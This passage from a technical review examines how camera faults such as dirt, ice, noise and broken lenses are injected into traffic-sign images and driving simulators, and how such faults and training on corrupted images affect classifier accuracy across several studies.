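The group applied each configuration to every image in the German, Belgian and Italian datasets. The three test sets contain 16,234 images, so this produced about 1.67 million corrupted test images. Three standard networks then classified these images: AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. All three were pretrained on a large collection of general photographs, and the group had retrained them on traffic signs.

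For faults with several configurations, the 2022 study reports the smallest and the largest accuracy drop. The largest drops are hard to compare across faults, because a set of 36 dirt pictures is more likely to include an extreme one than a set of three condensation pictures. An average over all 103 configurations would also be misleading, since dirt and broken lenses make up 51 of them.

The severities are also unevenly spaced. The brightness factors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 6, 7.5, 10 and 15, and a factor of 1 would leave the image unchanged. At a factor of 1.5, a numeral with a pixel value of 40 on a background of 200 becomes 60 on 255, which is easy to read. At 6 it becomes 240 on 255, which is barely visible, and at 7.5 both values reach 255 and the numeral disappears. The test bed has no setting between 1.5 and 6, so it can't show where in this range recognition fails. Ceccarelli and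 Secci's list for street scenes included 3 and 4.5.

The dirt and broken-lens overlays come from ActionVFX, a stock library of visual effects, and only have to look convincing to a viewer. The appearance of a real deposit in the image depends on the camera and its distance from the glass, but neither study matches the overlays to a particular camera.

An injected fault sometimes breaks the software instead of just making recognition harder. Ceccarelli and Secci's version of missing demosaicing doubled the width and height of the image. Four of their six detectors then scored 0% and a fifth crashed, while the sixth found cars almost as well as before. The poor scores were at least partly due to the image size, which a real fault of this kind would probably not change. The sign test bed's software resizes these images.

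### Merged classes hide some dangerous errors

The Florence studies sort signs into eight or nine broad categories, which limits what their accuracy figures can show. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 are both round with a red border and a black number, so they probably belong to the same category. If they do, confusing them would not count as an error.

The use of broad sign categories matters most for faults that destroy fine detail. Blur that makes a 3 look like an 8 leaves the sign round and its border red, so the classifier can still choose the right category. It can also do so when noise or drops of water hide only the number. The reported accuracy drops for these faults are therefore probably smaller than they would be for a classifier that has to read the speed limit. Lost colour may be an exception, because colour helps define the categories.

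Merging classes also raises the accuracy of random guessing. With eight equally common categories, random guesses are right 12.5% of the time, as Atif and colleagues note in the 2023 study. With 43 classes, they would be right 2.3% of the time. An accuracy of 50% on corrupted images is therefore a weaker result in this test bed than it would be on the full German task.

The merged classes allow a fair comparison between two classifiers or two faults within the same test, but they cannot be used to measure how often a car would adopt the wrong speed limit. Berghoff and colleagues kept the 43 classes, but their image changes do not include ice, dirt or a broken lens.

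### Dirt that moves with the sign

The second limitation is that the datasets consist of cropped signs. The Florence software overlays a dirty-lens image on the crop, as if the sign filled the camera's entire view, but real dirt stays in one place in the frame while the sign moves past it.

Adding faults to a cropped sign image instead of the full camera frame greatly exaggerates the damage for some faults. In a crop of 100 × 100 pixels, 1,000 dead pixels cover a tenth of the image. Spread evenly over the full 1360 × 1024 frame of the German camera, only about seven of them would fall inside that crop. For other faults, the crop may make the test too easy. A bird dropping wider than a distant sign hides it completely, while a picture of scattered dirt laid over the crop leaves parts of the sign visible.

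Cropping also affects tests that use several images of the same sign. An overlay in the same position in every crop always hides the same part of the sign, so a second image adds less information than it would on the road. Real dirt might cover the number at 40 m, the border at 30 m and nothing at 20 m. The fixed overlay therefore probably makes the test bed harder for methods that combine frames than real dirt would.

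The Belgian dataset's three images of each sign come from different cameras, so applying the same scratch to all three means that three lenses have broken in exactly the same way. Rain or cold could plausibly affect all the cameras on a roof at once, but a flying stone would not. In their tests with stereo cameras, which take two parallel images, Ceccarelli and Secci injected each fault into only one of the two images.

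Crops also leave out detection, so the test bed can't record cases in which ice stops the detector from finding the sign at all.

### Faults that come and go in a recording

Possenti and colleagues (2026) published a toolkit that works on full frames in their original order. It contains 41 routines for cameras: 15 for hardware faults, 13 for environmental faults, 4 for calibration, 6 for software and 3 for combinations. Faults that can vary in strength have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme.

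The toolkit injects faults in bursts, which are unbroken runs of faulty frames. The user can list the bursts in a file or have the toolkit generate them at random from settings such as their number, their length and the share of faulty frames. At ten frames a second, a 20-frame burst lasts two seconds. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 50 m in that time, so the burst could affect most of the frames taken as the car approaches a sign.

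Permanent damage keeps the same pattern throughout a burst, so a crack stays in the same place in the frame while the sign moves past it. Temporary faults get a new random pattern in each frame. Some combinations include both kinds, such as a fixed crack with changing condensation. The toolkit can also deliver frames late or repeat the last good frame, which is impossible with single, unordered images.

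For every frame, a log records the fault, the affected camera part, the severity, the burst and the random seeds. A seed is the number a program starts from when it generates random choices, so the same seed always produces the same pattern. Anyone who has the clean frame and the log can regenerate the corrupted frame exactly. The log also shows when each fault began and ended, so a fault detector's output can be checked against it.

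The toolkit applies at most one entry from its fault list to each frame, so faults occur together only in the three combinations it defines. The team set the severity levels mostly by rule of thumb and did not calibrate them against damaged sensors, so "severe" dirt and "severe" blur may not be equally common or equally harmful. The 2026 paper illustrates the toolkit with example frames but does not measure how well any classifier performs on them.

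### Faults in a driving simulator

In a simulator, a misclassification changes what the car does and therefore the next image, whereas a recording stays the same whatever the classifier outputs. CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, sends images from a virtual camera to the driving software and moves the car according to the commands the software returns.

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault injector that intercepts the camera image, alters it and passes it on. The injector can also flip bits in hardware, disturb the weights of a neural network, and delay or drop data. The team measured the effects on driving, such as the share of trips completed in time, the number of traffic violations per kilometre, and the time from the injection to the first violation. A longer time gives the car more opportunity to detect the fault. In one experiment, delaying the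 driving commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds, made violations much more frequent.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested their faults in CARLA. They ran 150 trips without faults (golden runs), then repeated them with each of 17 configurations, for a total of 2,700 trips and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians started in the same positions each time. There were 4 collisions in the golden runs, 5 in the runs with one dead pixel and 6 in those with banding, so neither fault had a clear effect. A completed trip is weak evidence that the software could detect what was around the car, because some trips succeeded with a completely black image when the car drove straight ahead and nothing was in its way.

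These experiments tested steering and obstacle avoidance but did not count misread signs. The images in Ceccarelli and Secci's runs were only 384 × 160 pixels. If the camera had a 90-degree field of view, a sign 0.6 m wide would be less than 6 pixels across at 20 m, too small to read. A simulator test of sign recognition would need images with much higher resolution.

Testers can also skip the image and alter what the recognition software reports. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) used both methods on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its injector added rain, fog, snow and mud to the vision software's input images, and separately changed the software's output. For sign recognition, a tester could change a speed-limit reading from 30 to 80 and see how fast the car goes. This would show the consequences of a misreading but not how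 likely a dirty lens is to cause one. Possenti and colleagues mention CarFASE, a later tool for CARLA, which its developers demonstrated on openpilot by altering brightness and adding scattered black and white pixels.

There are an enormous number of possible combinations of fault, moment and traffic situation, and most are harmless. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used machine learning to choose which to try on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their tool found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, searched automatically for dangerous weather and sensor faults, such as a covered camera. They found a range of failures in a driving system that had scored 100% on CARLA's own benchmark.

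*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, which applies a search of this kind to vehicles that combine cameras with lidar. According to Possenti and colleagues, FADE can inject faults into both sensors when the same weather would affect both. These searches deliberately target bad cases, so the number they find does not indicate how often such cases occur on the road.

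### Real equipment and the comparison with real faults

The most direct method is to damage or obstruct a real camera, for example by putting mud on the glass or turning the lens out of focus. Light then passes through the actual deposit, and the camera's own electronics process the result. Willson and colleagues did this on a small scale, putting particles on a window to test their model of dust shadows. On a moving car, a matching clean image is difficult to get because a second camera beside the first sees the sign from a slightly different position.

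Engineers can also inject faults into the electronics, for instance by interrupting the data link or feeding corrupted images to the vehicle's real computer. The car industry uses fault injection to demonstrate diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanisms catch. Possenti and colleagues regard their toolkit as a complement to hardware tests. They alter finished images so that the toolkit works with public recordings and does not need the manufacturer's internal software.

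Injecting faults into the finished image is less realistic, because a real sensor fault occurs before the image signal processor runs. If one blue cell of the sensor dies, a simple demosaicing method still uses it to estimate the blue value of its eight neighbours, which produces a patch of wrong colour 3 pixels wide. A more advanced processor might detect the dead cell and hide it entirely. The Florence software turns a pixel of the finished image black, which resembles neither outcome.

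Such differences matter only if they change the classifier's output. A simulated image of ice can look wrong to a person and still cause the same mistakes as real ice, or look convincing and cause different ones. Testing this requires running the same classifier on real and injected faults of similar severity and comparing the errors. Possenti and colleagues leave a comparison with real recordings of rain and snow to future work, and advise reading their toolkit's results as evidence of sensitivity to faults, not as safety figures. The 2023 Florence study discusses limitations such as its reliance on public data and the tuning of its networks, but does not compare its injected images with those from a faulty camera.

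Even perfectly realistic faults would not be enough to calculate the risk on the road. If each image has at most one fault, the overall error rate is:

share of images misread = Σ p · e

The sum covers all faults, counting the clean state as one. For each, p is the share of images it affects and e is the classifier's error rate on those images. Injection tests measure e but not p. A fault that affects 1% of images and makes the classifier misread 60% of them adds 0.6 percentage points to the sum, almost as much as the 0.65% error rate of the best single network on clean German images. If the same fault affects one image in 100,000, it adds only 0.0006 points, but an injection test shows the same accuracy drop in both cases.

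## How much accuracy a single-image classifier loses

The Florence test bed provides the most detailed figures on accuracy loss for traffic signs. Atif and colleagues trained AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2 on clean images only, then gave each network one corrupted image at a time. The three designs are from 2012, 2015 and 2018, so the results are partly out of date.

### Losses from the thirteen faults

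The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost to each fault, as a range from its least to its most harmful configuration. Faults with a single number have only one configuration.

| Fault | Germany (99.35% clean) | Italy (96.03% clean) | Belgium (99.72% clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noise reduction | 3.4–57.4 | 5.7–64.4 | 0.2–77.0 |
| Wrong brightness | 3.4–40.2 | 1.9–60.1 | 0.2–67.3 |
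| Broken lens | 15.7–52.5 | 10.8–35.4 | 1.6–53.2 |
| Ice | 3.3–26.5 | 2.2–59.9 | 0.9–39.4 |
| Failed colour filter | 13.2 | 14.8 | 39.9 |
| Missing demosaicing | 3.1 | 18.6 | 2.7 |
| Blur | 1.0–4.8 | 12.3–18.0 | 2.8–13.5 |
| Rain | 3.5–13.0 | 2.2–17.0 | 0.6–13.3 |
| Dead pixels | 0.0–11.8 | 0.8–11.1 | 0.2–6.0 |
| Dirt | about 0–2.3 | 0.1–11.6 | 0.0–1.9 |
| Banding | 3.1–4.7 | 0.9–5.9 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Condensation | 0.1–1.9 | 0.5–2.9 | 0.2–0.9 |
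| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Chromatic aberration barely affects accuracy, and condensation always lowers it by less than 3 points. Noise, wrong brightness, ice and a broken lens lower it the most, by at least 26 points on every dataset in their worst configurations.

The losses vary widely, though. On the Belgian signs, the weakest noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and the strongest by 77. These two extremes do not show how much noise a classifier can take before it becomes unreliable. Even the least harmful of the 15 broken-lens overlays, however, lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on the German and Italian signs.

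Each entry in the table comes from the network that did best under that fault, but a car would have to use one network for all faults. AlexNet would be a reasonable choice on these results, since it did best on all three datasets under noise, wrong brightness, ice, broken lenses and rain.

Some of AlexNet's reported losses on the German signs are too large. AlexNet classified 96.07% of the clean German signs correctly, 3.28 points less than MobileNetV2, and its smallest reported losses on them are nearly all between 3.1 and 3.5 points. The study apparently measured these losses from MobileNetV2's clean score. If so, the weakest noise, ice or rain barely reduced AlexNet's accuracy.

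The damage from lost colour is more surprising, because the signs' outlines and numerals survive. Without colour, the best network's errors on the 2,505 Belgian test images rose from 7 to about 1,007. With the merged categories, a network can score very well on clean images by relying on colour.

The best network stayed above blind guessing, which would be right about one time in eight or nine, under every fault. Its lowest accuracy was 22.75%, under the strongest noise on the Belgian signs. But some categories are more common than others, so a classifier can beat blind guessing by giving the same answer every time. In other tests on the Italian signs, one of the group's classifiers failed to learn and scored 31.71% in one setting and 36.00% in another, which may be the share of signs in the most common category. Accuracy on the Italian signs fell to similar levels under the worst noise (31.67%),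 brightness (35.89%) and ice (36.15%). The networks may therefore have extracted almost no useful information from those images, though only a list of their answers could confirm this.

### The CURE-TSR tests

*CURE-TSR* (2017) reports how accuracy losses grow as conditions become more severe. Its dataset contains more than two million images of 14 sign types, taken from Belgian street video and from streets simulated in the game software Unreal Engine 4. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology used video-effects software to add 12 conditions: loss of colour, lens blur, Gaussian blur, codec errors, darkening, overexposure, a dirty lens, noise, rain, snow, haze and shadow. Codec errors occur when video is compressed or unpacked, and they move parts of the picture out of place.

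Each condition has five levels, which Temel, Chen and AlRegib set by eye for the underlying Belgian video (*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, 2019). Level 1 has no visible effect on the signs, and level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. The team applied the effects to whole frames before cutting out the signs, so a patch of dirt can miss the sign, unlike in the Florence test bed.

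The team trained seven classifiers on 7,292 clean images of real signs and tested them on 3,334 images at each level of each condition, or 200,040 in total. Six were simple statistical methods that used grey values, colour values or edge directions. The seventh was a neural network with only two convolutional layers, which search an image for local patterns. All seven are far weaker than the networks in use today.

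*CURE-TSR* reports losses in percent, which presumably means percentage points. Codec errors caused the largest losses, lowering every method's accuracy by at least 30 points at level 1 and at least 46 at level 5. Lens blur, Gaussian blur and overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27 points at severe levels, but these losses built up more gradually. Much of the loss from rain occurred at level 1, because even light rain put drops all over the picture. More dirt on the lens did not always lower accuracy further, since the new dirt often didn't cover the sign.

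Severe loss of colour reduced the accuracy of the methods based on colour or edge directions by at least 10 points, while the methods trained on grey values lost almost nothing. The effect of a failed colour filter therefore depends on what the classifier learned to use, and a network trained without colour would be almost unaffected.

Darkening lowered accuracy by a few percentage points at most, because the team normalised every image before classification by subtracting its average pixel value and dividing by the spread of its values. This restores the contrast of a darkened sign, but not of an overexposed one that has lost its detail. The Florence study reports one range for all brightness faults, so it doesn't show this difference between dark and bright images.

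The team also tried adding images to the training set:

- **Mirrored copies** of the real signs lowered average accuracy by 6.78 points, probably because many signs are asymmetric. A mirrored "no left turn" sign is a "no right turn" sign.
- **Corrupted copies** of 20 real images per sign type lowered it by 0.45 points.
- **Corrupted simulator images**, 220 different ones per sign type, raised accuracy in 72 of the 84 combinations of method and condition.

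Adding the simulator images to the training data raised the small neural network's accuracy by 2.22 points on average and that of the other methods by between 0.20 and 2.92 points. Averaged over the methods, accuracy improved most on images with Gaussian blur, by 3.97 points, and fell slightly on images with codec errors. Accuracy in haze rose by 2.22 points although the added images included no haze. The team attributes this to its artificial haze being partly made of blur and overexposure, which the classifiers had now been trained on.

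The corruptions themselves may not have caused these gains. The corrupted real images were copies of signs already in the training set, but the simulator images also added new viewing angles and lighting. *CURE-TSR* does not report a comparison with clean simulator images, which would have separated the two effects. Later work on training with corrupted images reached more favourable results.

### What the faults remove from the image

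*CURE-TSR* attributes its largest accuracy losses to image structure that disappears, as under blur and overexposure, or is displaced, as with codec errors. This explanation also fits much of the Florence data. Chromatic aberration leaves shapes intact. Ice and cracks hide parts of the sign and add false edges, and strong noise hides the edges of a numeral among thousands of false ones.

Lost colour doesn't fit this pattern, because it leaves the structure intact. The small losses from blur on the German signs don't fit well either. They are at most 4.8 points, compared with at least 27 in *CURE-TSR*. This is probably partly because the German signs were merged into categories, and a category can remain recognisable when blur hides the number on a sign. *CURE-TSR* has separate classes for signs such as "no left turn" and "no right turn", which differ only in their inner details.

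Atif and colleagues looked for a reason why some networks coped better than others. They used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image a classifier relied on. LIME divides the image into patches, hides many random combinations of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

probability of the chosen class ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

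Here z is 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one. A large weight w means hiding the patch would lower the probability a lot. A heat map shows the weights as colours on the image.

In the examples Atif and colleagues chose, AlexNet's important patches were strong and spread across the sign, while InceptionV3's were mostly crowded into one area. On a blue circular sign, both InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2 had only a few strong patches, mostly next to each other. Atif and colleagues conclude that this clustering is "most likely" why InceptionV3 was the least robust, since one scratch can cover all the patches it relies on.

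The maps are weak evidence for this idea, though the idea is reasonable. LIME runs small experiments on the classifier, so a map can support a claim about which patches mattered for one answer on one image, but not about why one network loses more accuracy than another over thousands of images. The three networks also differ in depth, size and training settings, any of which could cause the difference. The study shows a handful of maps and does not measure how spread out the patches are across a test set.

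The accuracy figures do not match the explanation very well either. Relying on scattered patches should help against faults that hide part of a sign, but AlexNet also did best under noise and wrong brightness, which affect every patch. Dirt hides parts of a sign, yet InceptionV3 did best against it on the Italian and Belgian images. A better test would cover each network's important patches, then equally large patches chosen at random, and compare the losses in accuracy over the whole test set.

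### Missed signs and other driving tasks

All these losses apply only once the detector has found the sign. Temel and colleagues tested detection on 49 Belgian video clips of 300 frames each, to which they added the same 12 conditions at five levels. They ran the two best algorithms from a 2017 competition, one of which first identified the condition, then adjusted the contrast and removed noise accordingly.

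On average, severe conditions cut precision (the share of reported signs that are right) by 29% and recall (the share of real signs that the algorithm finds) by 68%. The bad images therefore led mainly to missed signs, with a smaller increase in the proportion of false reports.

The success rates of detection and recognition multiply. If a detector finds 30% of the signs and the classifier identifies 60% of those correctly, the vehicle correctly identifies only 18% of all signs, though a test of recognition alone would give 60%. Both algorithms are from 2017, so the size of the loss is out of date, but a better classifier still can't identify a sign that the detector has missed.

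Ceccarelli and Secci found a different order of severity when they tested six programs that detect cars. They scored each program by average precision, which combines how many of the cars it finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. On clean images, the programs scored between 86% and 90%.

Dead pixels and banding lowered the six detectors' scores by at most about 4 points, and most scratches and dirt had little effect. Chromatic aberration was the mildest fault for sign classifiers but one of the most damaging for the detectors. Its weakest version reduced FastBox's score from 86.63% to 23.03%, and its strongest reduced it to 0.81%. Without colour, most of the detectors scored below 10%. Only FastBox had been trained with colour changes, in the form of changes to brightness and contrast.

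The difference for chromatic aberration could come from the task, since a detector has to place a bounding box precisely. The software settings also differed, with four versions of the fault for cars and one for signs. Either way, a fault that is harmless to a sign classifier can still disable another function that uses the same camera.

The simulated driving program from the same study was trained on images with blur, noise, missing pixels and altered colours. Blur and noise were still among the worst faults, along with condensation, a broken lens and a black image. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads the program could usually still avoid the car in front, which suggests that large nearby objects were clear enough to detect in the corrupted images, but the course of the road was not.

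### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Newer networks have done better in some tests, but these tests use either naturally poor sign images or corrupted general photographs and videos. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the tests on signs, compared 19 networks on 454 types of sign from around the world and scored them again on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. These crops lack fine detail, as blurred images do, although the camera is working normally.

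The comparison includes vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text.

| Network | Type | All test images | Small crops | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional network | 92.60% | 87.68% | 4.92 |
| ConvNeXt | Newer convolutional network | 94.28% | 90.88% | 3.40 |
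| ViT | Vision transformer | 92.44% | 86.22% | 6.22 |
| MAE | Vision transformer that first learned to fill in hidden patches | 91.60% | 83.32% | 8.28 |
| CLIP | Vision-language model | 95.33% | 93.13% | 2.20 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language model | 94.06% | 89.26% | 4.80 |

ViT, MAE and CLIP use the same transformer design to process images, but lose between 2.20 and 8.28 points of accuracy. How a network was trained evidently matters more here than whether it is a transformer. Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP's ability to make up for missing detail to what it learned from text. But CLIP was also pretrained on far more images than the other two, and the comparison can't separate these causes. CLIP still needed training on traffic signs, since it identified only 6.64% of them beforehand.

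The training set also contained blurred and noisy copies, so these networks had an advantage over the clean-trained ones in Florence.

Tests on general photographs also show that whether a model is a transformer is a poor guide to its robustness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compares error rates under altered brightness, with ResNet-50's set at 100 and lower scores being better. The smallest vision transformer scored 223 and a larger one of the same family scored 42, while three sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored between 52 and 68. Noise is still a problem for CLIP. In *SwordBench* (2026), its accuracy on general photographs fell visibly starting at severity level 3 of 5 for one type of noise and level 4 for another. Those were the only corruptions that had a consistent effect across versions of the model.

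A general-purpose vision-language model can describe a sign without choosing from a fixed list. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four systems based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 30 British signs. They covered part of each sign with an opaque rectangle, a fair imitation of thick mud or snow on the lens. A language model then graded each description from 0 to 10, and a second check determined whether the description meant the same as a reference text.

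The share of descriptions scoring above 7 fell from 60% with the whole sign visible to 28% with half visible and 8% with 30% visible. The second check rejected as wrong 22% of the high-scoring descriptions of fully visible signs and 63% of those at 30% visibility. This check was strict and sometimes rejected answers that an ordinary reader would accept, and the reference texts were the team's own paraphrases.

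Much newer models still lose accuracy on bad images. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open vision-language models with questions about everyday and driving videos that had 12 artificial corruptions. The models lost 7.8 to 11.4 points compared with clean videos. In the everyday videos, obstructed glass and poor focus did the most harm, while overexposure did relatively little. The questions were about things like whether the car had stopped at a red light, so the losses do not apply directly to reading signs.

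He et al. also tested the models on real driving footage. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat a similar-sized version of Cosmos-Reason2 in artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, but lost to it in all four real conditions. If the same happens with traffic signs, the network that does best with injected faults may not be the best on the road. But the real and artificial clips also differed in their scenes and questions, so unrealistic simulation may not fully explain the reversal.

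## Training on faulty images and repairing images

The Florence networks were trained only on clean images, so their training included no examples of the ice, scratches and heavy noise used in the tests. Engineers can add faulty images to the training set, or leave the classifier unchanged and repair each image before classification.

### What a network learns from corrupted copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images to the training set. The ordinary kind shifts, rotates or recolours them a little. For camera faults, a program injects ice, blur or dead pixels instead, and every copy keeps the label of its original. Training then tries to minimise the error over all versions of all images:

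total error = Σ L(f(c(x)), y), summed over all images x and all faults c

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. One value of c stands for no fault, so the training set still includes the clean images. Since y is the same for every version of a sign, the network performs best when it uses features that survive most of the faults. A network that distinguishes signs by colour alone cannot tell the greyscale copies apart, so training to reduce L adjusts the weights to make more use of shape.

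Training sets should include clean images as well as faulty ones, because a network trained only on faulty images can be less accurate on clean ones. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018) tested networks on photographs of 257 kinds of object. A network trained only on the heaviest artificial haze classified 72.9% of the clear photographs correctly, compared with 81.0% for one trained on clear photographs.

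Augmentation requires more training. With the 103 fault configurations of the Florence test bed, each clean image becomes 104 images, so the German training set grows from 39,210 images to about 4.1 million. The corrupted versions of the three datasets take up about 100 gigabytes when compressed. Zhao and colleagues, who used ordinary augmentation for their worldwide sign collection, enlarged it by only about 30%. Augmentation requires no extra computing in the car, because the network stays the same size and does the same calculations for each image.

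### Regular and augmented classifiers in Florence

Atif and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2 twice on each of the three datasets. They trained the "regular" classifiers on clean images, with the usual shifting and rescaling, and the "augmented" classifiers on the clean images and their corrupted copies, without shifting or rescaling.

The table gives the accuracy under the most harmful configuration of each fault, first for the best regular classifier and then for the best augmented one.

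| Fault | Germany | Italy | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong brightness | 59.2% → 99.0% | 35.9% → 45.8% | 32.4% → 66.8% |
| Missing noise reduction | 41.9% → 99.9% | 31.7% → 64.9% | 22.8% → 85.9% |
| Ice | 72.9% → 100% | 36.2% → 89.4% | 60.3% → 97.6% |
| Broken lens | 46.9% → 90.2% | 60.7% → 94.8% | 46.5% → 99.6% |
| Failed colour filter | 86.1% → 100% | 81.2% → 98.2% | 59.8% → 98.6% |
| Blur | 94.6% → 99.6% | 78.0% → 97.5% | 86.2% → 99.7% |
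| Dirt | 97.0% → 100% | 84.5% → 97.2% | 97.8% → 99.7% |

These gains are very large. Loss of colour had lowered the Belgian classifier's score by about 40 points, but it becomes a minor problem once the network has trained on greyscale signs.

Excess brightness and noise remain difficult for the augmented classifiers on the Italian and Belgian signs. The classifiers handle dark images well and lose accuracy only at brightness factors above 1.5. At the highest factor, 15, every pixel value above 17 becomes 255, so most of the sign can turn white. With noise below level 1, on a scale that runs to 5, accuracy stays above 90%. Ice is difficult when the overlay covers a large part of the sign.

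The German signs are the exception, with at least 99% accuracy even under the worst noise and brightness. Atif and colleagues suspect that the larger training set and higher image resolution explain the high accuracy under noise.

Augmentation also changes which network is best. AlexNet was often the most robust of the regular classifiers, but it gained little from augmentation. With augmentation, MobileNetV2 became the best network for the Italian signs and for most tests on the German ones. A carmaker that chose its network by testing versions trained on clean images could therefore choose the wrong one.

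### Why clean images improved as well

Augmentation also reduced errors on clean images. The best classifier's errors fell from 82 to 0 of 12,570 German images, from 46 to 9 of 1,159 Italian images and from 7 to 3 of 2,505 Belgian images. The Belgian drop of four images could be luck, but the other two are too large for that. However, errors tend to come in runs of images of the same sign, so the number of signs affected may be smaller than the number of images.

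Atif and colleagues looked for the reason with LIME, a tool that estimates which patches of an image mattered for a classification. They show four Italian images that the regular MobileNetV2 misclassified and the augmented one classified correctly. The regular network relied on many weak patches all over the image, while the augmented one relied on a few strong patches. Atif and colleagues conclude that relying on fewer features is an advantage.

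This is hard to reconcile with their 2022 study, which attributed AlexNet's robustness to strong patches spread across the sign and InceptionV3's weakness to patches crowded together. The weights are also tiny, at around 0.00001 even for the "strong" patches. If they are read literally as changes in probability, hiding one of these patches would hardly affect the answer.

Longer training is a duller explanation, and I think a likelier one for part of the gain.

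Both kinds of classifier went through their training set ten times, but the augmented set was up to 104 times as large, so classifiers trained on it had their weights adjusted far more often. In a further experiment, MobileNetV2 was trained on the clean Italian images plus copies with chromatic aberration, which look almost the same. Its accuracy on clean images rose by 1.9 percentage points, more than half of the 3.3-point gain from training on all the faults together. The study did not include a regular classifier trained for equally long, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from longer training rather than from the faults themselves.

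### The same faults in training and test

A more serious limitation of the near-perfect scores is that the training and test sets contain different signs but the same 103 fault configurations. For example, the same 36 pictures of dirt cover the signs in both sets, so a network can learn to ignore those particular blotches. The results therefore show that it tolerates faults it has trained on, but not that it would tolerate a new pattern of dirt, let alone a kind of fault that was not included.

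A stricter test would be to train the model on 30 of the dirt pictures and test it on the other six, or to leave ice out of training. In an experiment close to the second option, Atif and colleagues (2023) trained MobileNetV2 13 times on the Italian signs, each time on the clean images and images with one kind of fault, and tested each version on all 13 faults. Training on dirt raised the lowest accuracy on dirty images from 74% to 96%.

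The next table compares these gains, in percentage points, with the largest gain from any other single fault. The accuracies are again for the most harmful configuration.

| Fault in the test images | Accuracy after clean training | Gain from training on this fault | Largest gain from another fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 30.4% | 54.1 | 12.4 (rain) |
| Broken lens | 56.9% | 35.6 | 1.9 (ice) |
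| Missing noise reduction | 31.8% | 35.5 | None |
| Banding | 71.9% | 25.4 | 22.2 (noise) |
| Dirt | 74.0% | 22.0 | 12.1 (broken lens) |
| Blur | 74.7% | 21.1 | 1.4 (broken lens) |
| Wrong brightness | 29.4% | 16.0 | 6.7 (condensation) |
| Condensation | 88.3% | 7.2 | 7.4 (broken lens) |

Some of the benefit carries over to other faults, but usually much less than half. The transfer can also be one-way: training on noise helped a lot against banding, but training on banding did not help against the worst noise. A network trained on only one fault, and never on noise, blur or broken lenses, would be nearly as vulnerable to those three as a regular classifier. The study does not include a network trained on twelve faults and tested on the thirteenth, which is the case a carmaker would most want to know about.

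### Evidence from other kinds of images

Studies of general photographs differ on how far training on one kind of corruption helps with others. *VITA* (2022) reports that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform white noise, although people can't tell the two apart. However, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise worked surprisingly well against corruptions that were not in the training set, and matched the best previous methods on a standard benchmark.

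In the Florence figures, training on speckle noise raised the lowest accuracy for eight of the other twelve faults, but not for dirt, dead pixels, blur or a broken lens.

How much training on altered images helps with a camera fault seems to depend largely on how closely the alterations resemble the fault. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports results on motion blur for networks that had never trained on it. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifts and rotations, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The paper warns that if gains come from such similarity, they may not extend beyond the benchmark.

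The severity of the faults in the training images matters as well as their kind. In the 2018 tests on photographs, a network trained on the mildest motion blur scored 72.6% on that blur but 23.4% on the heaviest, which was longer and ran in a different direction. A network trained on the heaviest blur scored 59.0% on it.

Training on the worst case is not always best, as a test with traffic signs showed. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used the snow and rain images of *CURE-TSR*, which have five levels of severity. They first trained a separate network to turn clean signs into snowy or rainy ones, then used its output to train a small classifier. In one version, the program chose the weather at random for each image. In another, it adjusted the weather in ten steps towards the conditions that were hardest for the classifier.

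For the heaviest rain, the second version reached 62.8% when trained on rain of the same severity and 70.2% when trained on level 2. For heavy snow, training on severe snow was better by 2 to 3 points. The team offers no firm explanation for the difference.

The same study tested AugMix, a popular method that blends several simple alterations of an image and contains no simulated weather. In the heaviest rain, a network trained with AugMix scored 29.7%, while one trained on clean signs without augmentation scored 57.9%. The study left out part of AugMix's usual training procedure, so the result may understate how well the method works. Still, general-purpose augmentation does not seem to be a safe substitute for training on images of the expected fault.

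Training with learned weather also reduced calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. In the heaviest snow, this error fell from over 30% for the network trained on clean images to about 20%, so the classifier was still badly overconfident. Training on the hardest weather found by search took much longer than training on randomly drawn weather, and was significantly better in only one of four comparisons.

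### Faults that match the driving conditions

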